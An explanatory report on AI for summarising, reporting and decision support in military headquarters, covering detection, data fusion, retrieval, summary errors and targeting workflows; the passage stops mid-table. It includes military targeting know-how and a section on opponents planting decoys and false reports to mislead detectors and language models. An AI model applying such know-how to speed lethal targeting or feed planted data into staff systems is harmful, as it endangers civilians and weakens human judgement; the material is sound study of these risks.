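# AI for Reporting, Summarising and Decision Support in Military Command Staffs

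## What a command staff does and what the software is for

A command staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information, plan, and write orders and reports for a military commander. Armies, navies and air forces keep staffs at every level from the battalion upwards, and a large headquarters may employ hundreds of people. Most of their work is reading, comparing, writing and briefing. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, mainly to sort and summarise incoming information and to draft outgoing documents. Much of the newer software relies on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and draft. The software's value to a headquarters depends on how often its output is right and whether the officer approving it can spot errors. Most of the public evidence on both points is American, with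 some from Ukraine, Israel and European research institutes.

### A day in a headquarters

Staffs call their timetable of meetings, briefings and deadlines the battle rhythm. *Improving the Battle Rhythm to Operate at the Speed of Relevance* (Prescott, 2021) describes the usual pattern for a large headquarters. Prescott, an American lieutenant colonel, was then on the training team at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway.

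An ordinary day starts with the information that arrived overnight. Subordinate units send situation reports, which are regular, formatted accounts of what has happened, what forces are doing and what they need. Units report supply figures separately. In the US Army, a logistics status report lists the fuel and ammunition a unit has on hand, how fast it is using them, and what it expects to need over the next one to three days. Drones and satellites provide images, and listening posts provide intercepted signals. Each section of the staff (intelligence, operations, supply and so on) uses this material to update its running estimate, which is its current view of its own field.

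From these estimates the staff compiles a situation report for the next headquarters up and a briefing for its own commander. Prescott describes two such briefings a day, typically one inside the headquarters and one with the subordinate commands. Their purpose is to understand the current situation, so the commander seldom makes decisions there. Working groups of staff officers prepare recommendations, and boards chaired by the commander or a senior delegate make the decisions. For a new task, the planners develop several possible plans, called courses of action, and present them to the commander for comparison. The staff then turns the chosen plan into an operations order, which sets out what subordinate units must do, when and why. Smaller changes go out as fragmentary orders, which amend an order already in force. The units then carry out their orders and send new reports.

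Prescott recommends that a full cycle of boards and orders take 96 to 120 hours for a joint headquarters in intense combat, because the preparations the headquarters has to arrange cannot realistically take effect within 72. Commanders often move faster than that. They visit units, hear new guidance from above and hand out new tasks on the spot, and the staff may learn of these only when the commander returns. This difference in pace is part of the appeal of software that drafts quickly.

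### Why reports go unread

The supply of data is growing much faster than the number of people who can look at it. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told a committee of the US Congress that the volume of data taken in by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which she directs, will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The agency analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the American armed forces. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites, has added more than 200 of them in recent years, and the NRO (2026) expects this growth to exceed what human operators can manage. Both agencies were making a case for investment in AI, and only part of what national agencies collect reaches a given headquarters, but there is little doubt that the supply of data is growing.

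Ukrainian forces use a system called DELTA to record and share what they see on the battlefield. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that in mid-2026 DELTA handled more than 75,000 video streams a day and added more than 8 million new objects to its digital map every month, or about three a second. The ministry does not give the length of a stream. If each lasted only ten minutes, there would be 12,500 hours of video a day, enough to occupy more than 1,500 people on eight-hour shifts.

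The most obvious reason material goes unused is that staffs have too few people to read it. Joseph Votel, the general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they lacked analysts. Martin (2026), a former Army intelligence analyst, agrees in *Drowning In Data* that there is a shortage and doubts that hiring could close it. Martin adds that conflicting accounts from different systems take up more time, because somebody has to reconcile them before anyone can act. Martin's broader claim that more data makes decisions worse has weaker support, because it relies on a survey of business leaders rather than command staffs. In that survey, by the software company Oracle, 86 percent said that the volume of data complicated their decisions.

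Other causes lie inside the headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that much of the data a staff needs exists only at individual units, often in slides or in spreadsheets that each unit formats differently. They note that the logistics status report has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staffs also create their own traffic. The U.S. Army's *Simplifying complex briefings* describes the frustration of company commanders when five staff sections ask them for the same information on the same day. Faster reading does not correct a report that was wrong when the unit sent it or supply a spreadsheet that never left the unit. Some of the most useful changes therefore involve little AI. In early 2026, Ukraine abolished two paper report forms for drone units,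 which now enter the same data directly in DELTA.

### Six functions of a decision support system

A decision support system is software that collects data and produces information, drafts or recommendations for a person who decides. Such systems are decades old, and early ones applied rules that programmers wrote. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define current AI-based systems by six functions. The examples below are based on theirs.

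| Function | What the software does | Example from staff work |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in reports, sensor data, orders and messages as they arrive and links them in one store | Bringing together overnight unit reports, position tracks and weather |
| Generate | Produces information that fits one user's job | Showing a supply planner which units will probably run short of ammunition first, with options for resupply |
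| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer sets up a screen for one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Producing situation updates and fragmentary orders in the required format |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the store | Removing from a summary whatever its recipient has no clearance to see |
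| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passing new stock figures to a logistics planning system without retyping |

CSET's definition is strict, since a system has to perform all six functions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, uses a looser definition, under which a system qualifies if it describes a situation, forecasts how it will develop or recommends an action. A chatbot that only condenses reports therefore meets SIPRI's definition but not CSET's. The looser definition is closer to how most people use the term, but the strict one draws attention to "ingest" and "interface", the unglamorous functions on which the others depend.

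Errors can enter at any of these points. Ingesting involves data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one record of an object or event. A bad match can merge two tank columns into one or count a single column twice. To trace such an error, a staff officer needs the record's provenance, meaning where the information came from, when, and who changed it. Language models can also hallucinate, that is, make statements that their sources do not support. Developers try to limit this with retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on.

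Summarising and drafting are nonetheless the tasks for which language models seem best suited. Johansson and Riihonen, at Tampere University in Finland, reached that conclusion in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). They questioned Microsoft's Copilot at length about possible military uses of language models and assessed its answers. They also had it summarise a handbook and a mission report, which it did well. When they repeated one conversation on another day, Copilot gave a different list of documents worth summarising, which they considered a serious concern for military use. The trial was informal and unscored, and it used a model that is now old, so it is better evidence that these tasks suit language models than of how accurately the models perform them.

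### From an overnight summary to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) stresses that the person who activates such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses almost the same definition. It also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. There is no internationally agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A language model that drafts orders is not an autonomous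 weapon, although a landmine, which contains no AI, counts as one on some readings.

For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The protection that person provides varies a good deal with the kind of output. Five cases show this, ordered from the least direct use of force to the most direct.

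When software summarises overnight reports, it leaves nearly every decision to the staff. An officer reads the summary, decides what the commander needs to hear, and answers for the briefing. If the software records which report each sentence came from, the officer can check the sentence against that report. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary shows that a report was left out. The officer will find it only by going back through the reports that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

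Software can also rank supply shortages by importance. The logistics officer still decides which unit gets the trucks, and can telephone the unit at the top of the list to check what it has. The risk is that a faulty stock report puts a unit near the bottom, where nobody thinks to call. Officers may err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should raise doubt, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is sound.

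A recommended plan is harder to check because there is no original to compare it with. It is a judgement about an enemy who has yet to respond, so it cannot be verified on the day as stock figures can. The commander has to weigh it against other courses of action, preferably including some that the staff devised without the software, then choose one and approve the order. Planners and subordinate commanders work through that order before anybody acts on it, so several people usually have a chance to notice a mistake, often over some days.

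When the software produces a ranked target list for approval, its output concerns whom or what to attack. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that builds such lists from correlations, making a person a candidate because data on their daily habits resemble data on people already under suspicion. The approver has to judge whether each entry is a lawful target, what harm an attack would do to civilians, and whether to attack at all. The approver cannot legally pass that judgement to the software. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* states that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

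Before launching a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, people choose the types of target, the area and the duration. They may then watch the weapon and keep the power to call off the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can choose and attack targets with no operator in contact.

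Of the five, the target list is the difficult one to classify. On paper it is decision support with a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. American policy, however, separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons according to who selected the target, and a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An officer who examines the evidence for each entry and strikes some of them off has plainly selected the rest, but under the same formal arrangement an officer could approve a hundred entries in an hour, at 36 seconds each, and it is doubtful whether that officer has selected anything. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can turn the human into a "passive approver".

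Configuration blurs the line further. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages it automatically. Decision support software can be similarly linked to weapons. Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them, so that approval is the last human step at headquarters before the units receive the order. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence of finding and striking a target, and AI that controls it. That distinction is easy to apply to an overnight summary or the V2U, but hard to apply to a target list without knowing how long the approver had, what evidence was on the screen, and how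 often people in that post have refused approval.

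## How sensor feeds and reports are turned into a summary

A line in a situation report has usually passed through several programs before a commander reads it. For example, a drone films a vehicle, one program marks it in the footage, another matches it with a patrol's report, and a language model writes the result into a paragraph. The next headquarters then condenses that paragraph. Real systems merge or skip some of these steps, and a person may do any of them by hand.

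| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Images, video, radio signals | Possible objects, with positions and scores | Missed objects, false alarms |
| Data fusion | Detections and reports from several sources | One record for each object or event | Wrong matches, one source counted twice |
| Storage | Fused records, unit reports, messages | A searchable store with times and provenance | Old entries that look current, missing provenance |
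| Retrieval | A question or a report heading | The passages that seem most relevant | Missing passages, outdated versions, several copies of one report |
| Summarising | The retrieved passages | A short text | Hallucination, omission, lost uncertainty |
| Filling a template | The text and stored figures | A report in the required format | Complete headings with little underneath |
| Passing it on | The finished report | Material for the next headquarters' summary | Loss at each level, delay, broken links to sources |

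A summary can have five kinds of error: hallucination, omission, stale data, lost uncertainty and double counting. Stale data was correct when it was recorded but no longer is. Lost uncertainty turns a "possible launcher" into a "launcher". Double counting presents one observation as several that agree. No single check finds all five. An officer who compares a sentence with its source will catch a hallucination but not a stale position, because the source gives the same position. The comparison also misses double counting when a claim's three sources all trace back to the same drone.

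Most public measurements of these steps come from civilian work in disaster relief, medicine and news. They are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often a military system makes them.

### Detecting objects

Detection software scores each part of an image for how closely it resembles a vehicle, a person or whatever else the staff is looking for, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more vehicles but raises more false alarms. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) compared ready-made detectors on aerial images. OWLv2 raised 2.2 false alarms for every object it found. Grounding DINO raised only 160 in the whole test but missed too many objects for practical use. It also drew a single box around two neighbouring basketball courts, and the same mistake with vehicles would count two as one.

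The number of false alarms an analyst has to clear for each real detection depends mainly on how rare the target is. In an invented example, a detector scans 100,000 image tiles, of which 20 hold a vehicle. It detects 95 percent of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of empty tiles. It finds 19 vehicles (20 × 0.95) and raises about 500 false alarms (99,980 × 0.005), so the analyst receives about 519 alerts, of which about one in 27 is real. False alarms outnumber real detections despite the low error rate because there are about 5,000 empty tiles for every vehicle.

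The share of alerts that are real, called precision, is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of tiles that hold a target, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applied this formula to software that spots AI-generated images. If one image in a hundred were artificial, nearly nine in ten alerts from a combination of detectors would be false, while more than half the alerts from a single detector with a much lower false alarm rate would be real. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) reports the same problem in the search for small landmines in drone imagery. The methods scored well on a standard measure of how reliably a detector ranks targets above background, but their precision was low over the full area, where mines were extremely sparse.

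A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that it has the same error rates as the first. The result depends on how the staff combines the two sensors' reports and on whether their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Alerts | Real vehicles among them | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 519 | 19 | 1 |
| Second sensor must confirm, errors independent | 21 | 18 | 2 |
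| Either sensor can raise an alert, errors independent | 1,017 | 20 | Almost none |
| Second sensor must confirm, but a fifth of the false alarms fool both | 120 | 18 | 2 |

Requiring confirmation removes nearly all the false alarms (500 × 0.005 leaves two or three) but misses one more vehicle. Much of this benefit depends on the two sensors making independent errors, as the last row shows. If tractors or decoys that fool both sensors cause a fifth of the first detector's false alarms, about 100 false alarms pass the second check, and only 15 percent of the alerts are real.

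Different sensors often make errors for the same reasons. In tests with simulated weather, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that snow and rain made detectors miss flying drones but did not make them raise false alarms. Two cameras in the same snowstorm will therefore tend to miss the same object. Running a second program on the same image is also not equivalent to adding a second sensor. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a detector on a drone sent pieces cut from each image to another model on the ground, and the change in false detections was indistinguishable from zero. At two frames a second, about 77 false detections a minute remained for each drone. The number an operator would see is unknown until software merges repeats across frames.

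Confidence scores help an analyst look at the most likely alerts first, but the same score can mean something different in a new place. The same researchers set their threshold to allow one false detection per frame and got up to three per frame at new locations. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) also notes that aerial detectors lose accuracy when the geography changes. A staff that moves to a new theatre would have to check its detectors on local images before relying on their scores.

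### Data fusion and one source counted twice

Fusion software compares position, time and description to decide whether two reports concern the same object. *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes how wrong matches arise in a network of sensors. When several sensors detect new objects at the same moment, each sensor numbers its own, so different objects can get the same label. One object can also get several labels and appear several times. To keep different objects from sharing a label, the label can include the identity of the sensor that first detected the object, a simple form of provenance.

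Even when the match is right, the fused record can understate its error. Suppose two headquarters hold the same drone sighting of a vehicle, with a stated error of 100 metres (again an invented figure). They exchange estimates, and each combines the two as if they were independent. Combining two equally good independent estimates divides the error by the square root of two, so the stated error falls to 71 metres. After five exchanges it is 18 metres, though nobody has looked at the vehicle again. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that the stated error in such a loop shrinks towards zero and likens the effect to a rumour that becomes "true" in society.

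Engineers have known about this problem for decades and have two main ways of handling it. One is to track the pedigree of every piece of information through the network so that the software can subtract whatever two estimates have in common, as *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains. Where no such record exists, covariance intersection combines the estimates cautiously enough to be safe whatever the overlap. However, it often overestimates the error, according to Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*.

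Language models can make the same mistake with text. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had only the supplied reports to go on. The small open model Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims when given one report and 71 percent when given three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, the share rose from 21 to 90 percent. Adding a note that all the reprints came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note, but accepted all of them when the three reports were worded differently and came without the note.

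Those models are now old, and newer ones follow such instructions much better. This creates a different problem, because reports from one source are not always copies of each other. Three soldiers in a patrol who each look at a bridge provide more evidence than one soldier, but less than three separate patrols. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ give as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reports.

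*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested current models on problems of this kind. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, every report had a 65 percent chance of being right, and the correct conclusion could be calculated exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three single reports when their errors were independent, 1.7 at a dependence of 0.3, and one when they were pure copies. The researchers then told the models to count each source once. When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, which made their answers less accurate because they discarded good evidence. The instruction worsened the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when errors were independent and improved them when the reports were copies.

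A headquarters will seldom know how correlated its reports are, but it can record who saw what and how each report arrived. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) bases a rule on such records, adapted from the way Muslim scholars graded the people who handed down sayings of the Prophet. The software grades each link in a claim's chain of transmission and counts a second chain as support only if it is independent of the first. In trials, it rejected the second chain in all eight cases where it should have, including one where the chains shared an upstream source. This is encouraging, but the trials were too small to give an error rate.

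### Storage, retrieval and stale data

Fused records go into a store along with unit reports, messages and orders. Each entry needs at least two times, when the observation was made and when it arrived, because reports often come in late and out of order. If the software keeps only arrival times, a delayed sighting from 05:00 can replace one from 07:00. An entry's age also matters more for things that move than for fixed objects such as bridges. A vehicle that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour may be 20 kilometres away 40 minutes after the sighting.

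Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a more serious example from air planning. Security rules and poor communications often force American staffs to work on separate copies of their target lists. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still schedule an attack on it. A shared store greatly reduces this risk for everyone who can access it.

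Many retrieval systems rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, so last week's long engineering survey of a bridge may rank above this morning's one-line message that the bridge is down. Filtering by date helps, provided that the dates are correct and show when the observation was made.

The search may also return five passages that all repeat one report. Software can remove such copies if their wording is similar. Metales and colleagues lightly edited 200 news articles, and their text-matching program linked 92 percent of the edited versions to the originals. When language models reworded the same articles, the program linked none. Comparing names, places and other details worked much better on those rewrites, but this method identified only 17 percent of the articles that human journalists had derived from a common source. A headquarters that lets language models reword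 its reports therefore makes duplicates harder to find. It can avoid the problem by keeping the original report's identifier attached to each rewrite.

Retrieval lets a system base a summary on current documents. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) argues that asking a model for a report is often not enough, because the model lacks recent data and may produce statements that nobody can verify. The paper's system groups documents by topic, answers questions from retrieved passages and assembles the answers into a structured report. Researchers have largely not measured how much retrieval reduces hallucination in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured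 its rate in a complete system for open-source intelligence. That system used retrieval and had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

### What happens in the summary

*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) checks for hallucination and omission by comparing facts such as names and numbers across texts. A program can find hallucinated facts by checking the summary against its source, but it can count a fact as omitted only if a reference summary contains it, and headquarters rarely have a reference summary.

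Checking a summary only for contradictions with its source will miss most hallucinations. In summaries of book-length texts, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95 percent of unfaithful statements added material from outside the source, while 5 percent distorted the source, mostly by confusing names or relationships. Many models also tend to omit material from the middle of a long source, according to research that *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reviews, and summarising the source in parts has helped only sometimes. If overnight reports are sorted by time, the summary may therefore leave out material from the small hours.

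The loss of uncertainty in summaries has had less attention, though it may matter more to a commander. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three language models summarise 1,200 hospital documents for the next clinician, a task much like a shift handover in a headquarters. The documents contained 9,184 findings with qualifiers such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". The models dropped 45 to 50 percent of these findings. Of those they kept, 38 to 42 percent lost the qualifier and became definite statements. Less than a quarter of the findings reached the reader with their original degree of certainty. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertain statements raised that share to between 33 and 42 percent. Some of the omissions were presumably right, since a summary has to leave things out, but that doesn't justify removing qualifiers from the findings it keeps.

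Larger models are only slightly better at preserving the degree of certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports without changing their meaning. Claude Opus 4.7 altered the degree of certainty in 27 percent of them, against 29 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The models tested generally increased certainty more often than they decreased it. When five smaller models worked on whole radiology reports, the rates were only 2 to 5 percent, though the researchers had not validated that measurement against human judgement. When instructed to preserve certainty in scientific sentences, models increased and decreased it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40 percent of the sentences.

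It is safer to store the patrol's wording ("possible", "confirmed by two observers") in a separate field and copy it unchanged than to have the model state its own confidence. Research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that words such as "probably" in a model's answer do not reliably reflect its internal certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models stated an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were. Even a well-calibrated figure would describe the model's confidence in its own sentence, whereas the commander needs to know how sure the patrol was.

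### Filling the template

Fixed formats allow ordinary software to do part of the job. A program that copies a fuel figure from a database into a field cannot hallucinate a figure, but it will also copy a wrong one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that an air tasking order, the daily schedule of missions for aircraft, has a rigid structure meant for machines to read, and that existing programs generate it from the plan. They see more use for language models in the accompanying instructions, which people read. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes a mixed approach for reports on military simulations, in which language models extract structured data and write the analysis in separate steps, using a template for each type of report.

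A template can ensure that a report includes every heading, but it can't supply the information that belongs under each one. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared 261 machine-written situation reports on five natural disasters with 121 professional ones, mostly from United Nations agencies and other relief organisations. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports from samples of up to 400 social media posts a day. Kumar scored all the reports for 15 types of information, such as casualties, damage and access. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 out of 1, about the same as the professional reports' 0.821. Other automated graders scored the professional reports slightly higher.

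The figures under the headings were much worse. In the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. The main reason was that the posts did not contain the missing figures, so a better model could not have found them. The models were mostly faithful to the posts, since about 85 to 90 percent of the figures in the machine reports appeared there, and hand checks confirmed 24 of 25 such matches. In every comparison, the machine reports also gave their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the professional ones.

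Kumar advises reviewers to check figures, dates and sources and to pay little attention to whether the headings are there. Templates can help if they require a source and an observation time for each figure and allow the software to enter "unknown". Without that option, the model may fill in a required field even when the information is missing.

### From one headquarters to the next

Each finished report goes to the next headquarters, which summarises it along with reports from other units, so small losses add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each level has a 97 percent chance of passing on a given fact without dropping or altering it. After four levels (battalion, brigade, division and corps, for example), the chance that the fact is intact is 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent. If a decision depends on ten such facts and errors in them are independent, all ten will arrive intact only about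 30 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that every fact has the same chance of being lost at every level, regardless of what happened to it before. In practice, some facts are more likely to be lost than others. If 90 facts out of 100 are headline items that always survive, and the other ten are caveats or awkward details with a 70 percent chance of surviving each level, the first summary still keeps 97 of the 100. After four levels about 92 survive, which is better than the simple calculation suggests, but they include only two or three of the ten caveats. Average accuracy can therefore look good even when most of the caveats have been lost.

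If headquarters at every level use the same model and instructions, whatever survives the first summary will probably survive the next, and most of the loss will occur at the start. Belem and colleagues found this pattern when models repeatedly paraphrased scientific sentences. With radiology sentences, however, the damage kept growing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of them more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which passed texts through chains of translations, found that distortion fell with tighter instructions and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. But Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero made changes in certainty more common, so lowering it may protect facts while removing caveats.

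It is safer for each headquarters to have access to the original reports as well as the summary from the level below. *TreeReader* (2025), a program for reading academic papers, shows one way to organise this. It builds summaries from lower-level summaries and links each key point to the original passage. In a command staff, an officer with time to open such links could catch hallucinations and missing qualifiers. The officer could detect double counting only if the links led back to the first observation, and stale data only if they gave the time of that observation. The links would not help the officer find reports that the summary left out, and they would not work if the officer lacked the clearance or the connection to open the source.

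### Planted data and poor connections

An opponent can exploit the same weaknesses. Decoys can fool the detector, and false messages or social media posts can enter the store and later be retrieved. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agentic intelligence systems, which choose their own tools and steps, only under benign conditions. There is therefore little public evidence of how these systems would perform against deliberate deception.

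Metales and colleagues partly measured this using news. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles and repeated the false ones in several forms. Without a filter, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false claims. When a filter passed it only one report from each group of suspected copies, it accepted 9 percent of the false claims spread by plain copying, 14 percent of those in reworded copies and 34 percent of those in rewrites that added invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. It does not protect against several sources that coordinate a false story without copying one another. To check such a story, a staff needs evidence that the opponent does not control, such as a report from its own patrol.

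When a connection is poor, a system must either send less data or send it later. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) examined this choice for a satellite that looks for ships. Sending only the image tiles with a suspected ship cut the data to 29 percent of the full scene and lost 2 percent of the ships. Sending only a nine-byte record for each detection needs almost no capacity, but a quarter of the detections were false, and the analyst would have no picture to check them against. In the study of person detection from drones, the image pieces for checking needed about 2.5 megabits a second for each drone, or nearly 10 for four. If the link cannot carry this, the staff receive only the software's conclusions, without the images needed to check them.

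When a connection fails completely, the store keeps showing the last report it received. A unit that has lost its radio then looks the same as one with nothing new to report, unless the display shows the age of each entry and marks overdue reports as missing.

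## The argument that staff work is a more realistic use than autonomous weapons

Many people who work on military AI regard sorting, summarising and drafting as a more realistic use of the technology than autonomous weapons. "Realistic" can mean at least three things. A use may be technically workable with present software, legally and politically acceptable, or useful now to a headquarters with the data, people and networks it already has. A use can be realistic in one of these senses but not another. A program that drafts resupply orders can be workable and lawful and still do little for a brigade whose stock figures are wrong. The Harpy drone has hunted radars by itself for decades, so the technology is workable, but diplomats are still arguing over whether such weapons are acceptable.

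The argument for staff work rests on four premises:

1. Staffs spend much of their labour on clerical handling of data, such as copying, reformatting and reconciling it.
2. Present software can do much of this work.
3. Somebody can catch an error in a draft before anyone acts on it.
4. A human remains responsible for the decision.

The premises about labour and software concern whether using AI for staff work is workable and useful, and the premises about errors and responsibility concern whether it is acceptable. None of them is about weapons, but the conclusion compares staff work with autonomous weapons, so the argument also assumes that autonomous weapons do worse on the same points.

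### How much of the work is clerical

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes American planners reconciling and reformatting numerous spreadsheets and documents by hand, which takes up staff time, introduces mistakes and leaves briefings out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco heard much the same from practitioners. At practically every command they visited or spoke with, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system behind targeting and decision-making. They also draw on a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, which found that manpower limits air planning. They checked it against the Air Force's 2024 manual and found the procedures and timings about the same.

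This is good evidence that the labour exists, though it comes mainly from practitioners' accounts rather than recent counts of hours. It is less clear that all of it is merely clerical. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, point out that planning benefits the people who do it, so removing them from key parts of it loses some of that benefit. For example, an officer who rebuilds the fuel table every morning may learn which battalion's figures never add up, and would not learn this by having software produce the table.

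### Ammunition resupply in four steps

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked through two processes in detail to find out what software could take over. They started from the Army's experience with Maven Smart System, which 20 people reportedly used to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They then looked for other tasks that might benefit as much. One was supplying ammunition to artillery units, which run out sooner if software helps them fire sooner and more often.

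The process begins with a forecast of how much ammunition the units will need, based on the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the planned targets. The staff then collects figures for ammunition on hand and ammunition fired from the units' logistics status reports. An Army software team is developing a digital version of this report. Next, planners check the units' figures, find out what each supply point has, and write the ammunition order. The software could keep a draft of this order continuously up to date for a commander to review and send. The last step is a distribution plan, which matches trucks and crews to routes and must account for damaged roads, enemy threats and the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

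Most of this needs a shared database and a scheduling program. Parcel companies already solve similar scheduling problems, although the two researchers acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire. Language models have only a small part in the design, which makes it more credible because the software would not have to write freely about anything important.

The weak point is the collection of stock figures. In *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, Barron (2025), an Army major who trains supply staffs at Fort Irwin in California, explains why logistics status reports (LOGSTATs) are so often wrong. He describes platoons that run out of time to count and write "No change", and reports that never arrive because a network was down or a headquarters was moving. Staffs then combine the figures and pass them upwards without analysing them. The problem isn't new. In the U.S. Army's *Using LOGSTAT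 reporting to train as we fight*, trainers at Fort Polk in Louisiana put brigades' logistics reporting status below 48 percent over six consecutive exercises.

Units also disagree about what to count. A tank battalion that has just refuelled has more than 24,000 gallons in its vehicles. If the battalion counts that fuel as consumed because it has left the tanker trucks, the commander will underestimate how far the battalion can go. A program that adds up figures with different definitions will produce a precise but almost meaningless total.

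Barron gives a hypothetical example in which three battalions each ask for 5,000 gallons of fuel that they have no room for. The brigade requests more than 15,000 gallons from the division, which sends four tanker trucks with eight soldiers. Each battalion's supply company adds another truck with two soldiers. In total, seven trucks and fourteen soldiers make an unnecessary trip that a phone call could have prevented.

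Software could catch some of these errors. It could flag a company that reports more fuel than its tanks can hold, or one whose stock falls from 100 percent to 15 percent although it has not conducted an operation. An incorrect report of "no change" is harder to detect. It will conflict with a forecast if the platoon has been fighting all day, but after a quiet night it will match the forecast.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

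The other process is much larger. American air planners produce one day's air tasking order through a cycle that starts 72 hours before the first aircraft takes off. Two stages of the cycle overlap. The planners routinely handle hundreds of targets, each of which needs suitable weapons, aircraft, crews, refuelling and radio frequencies.

| Stage | Hours before execution | What planners do | Where software would help |
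|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into direction for the air campaign | Outside the analysis |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Nominate and rank targets | One current list instead of separate spreadsheets and slides |
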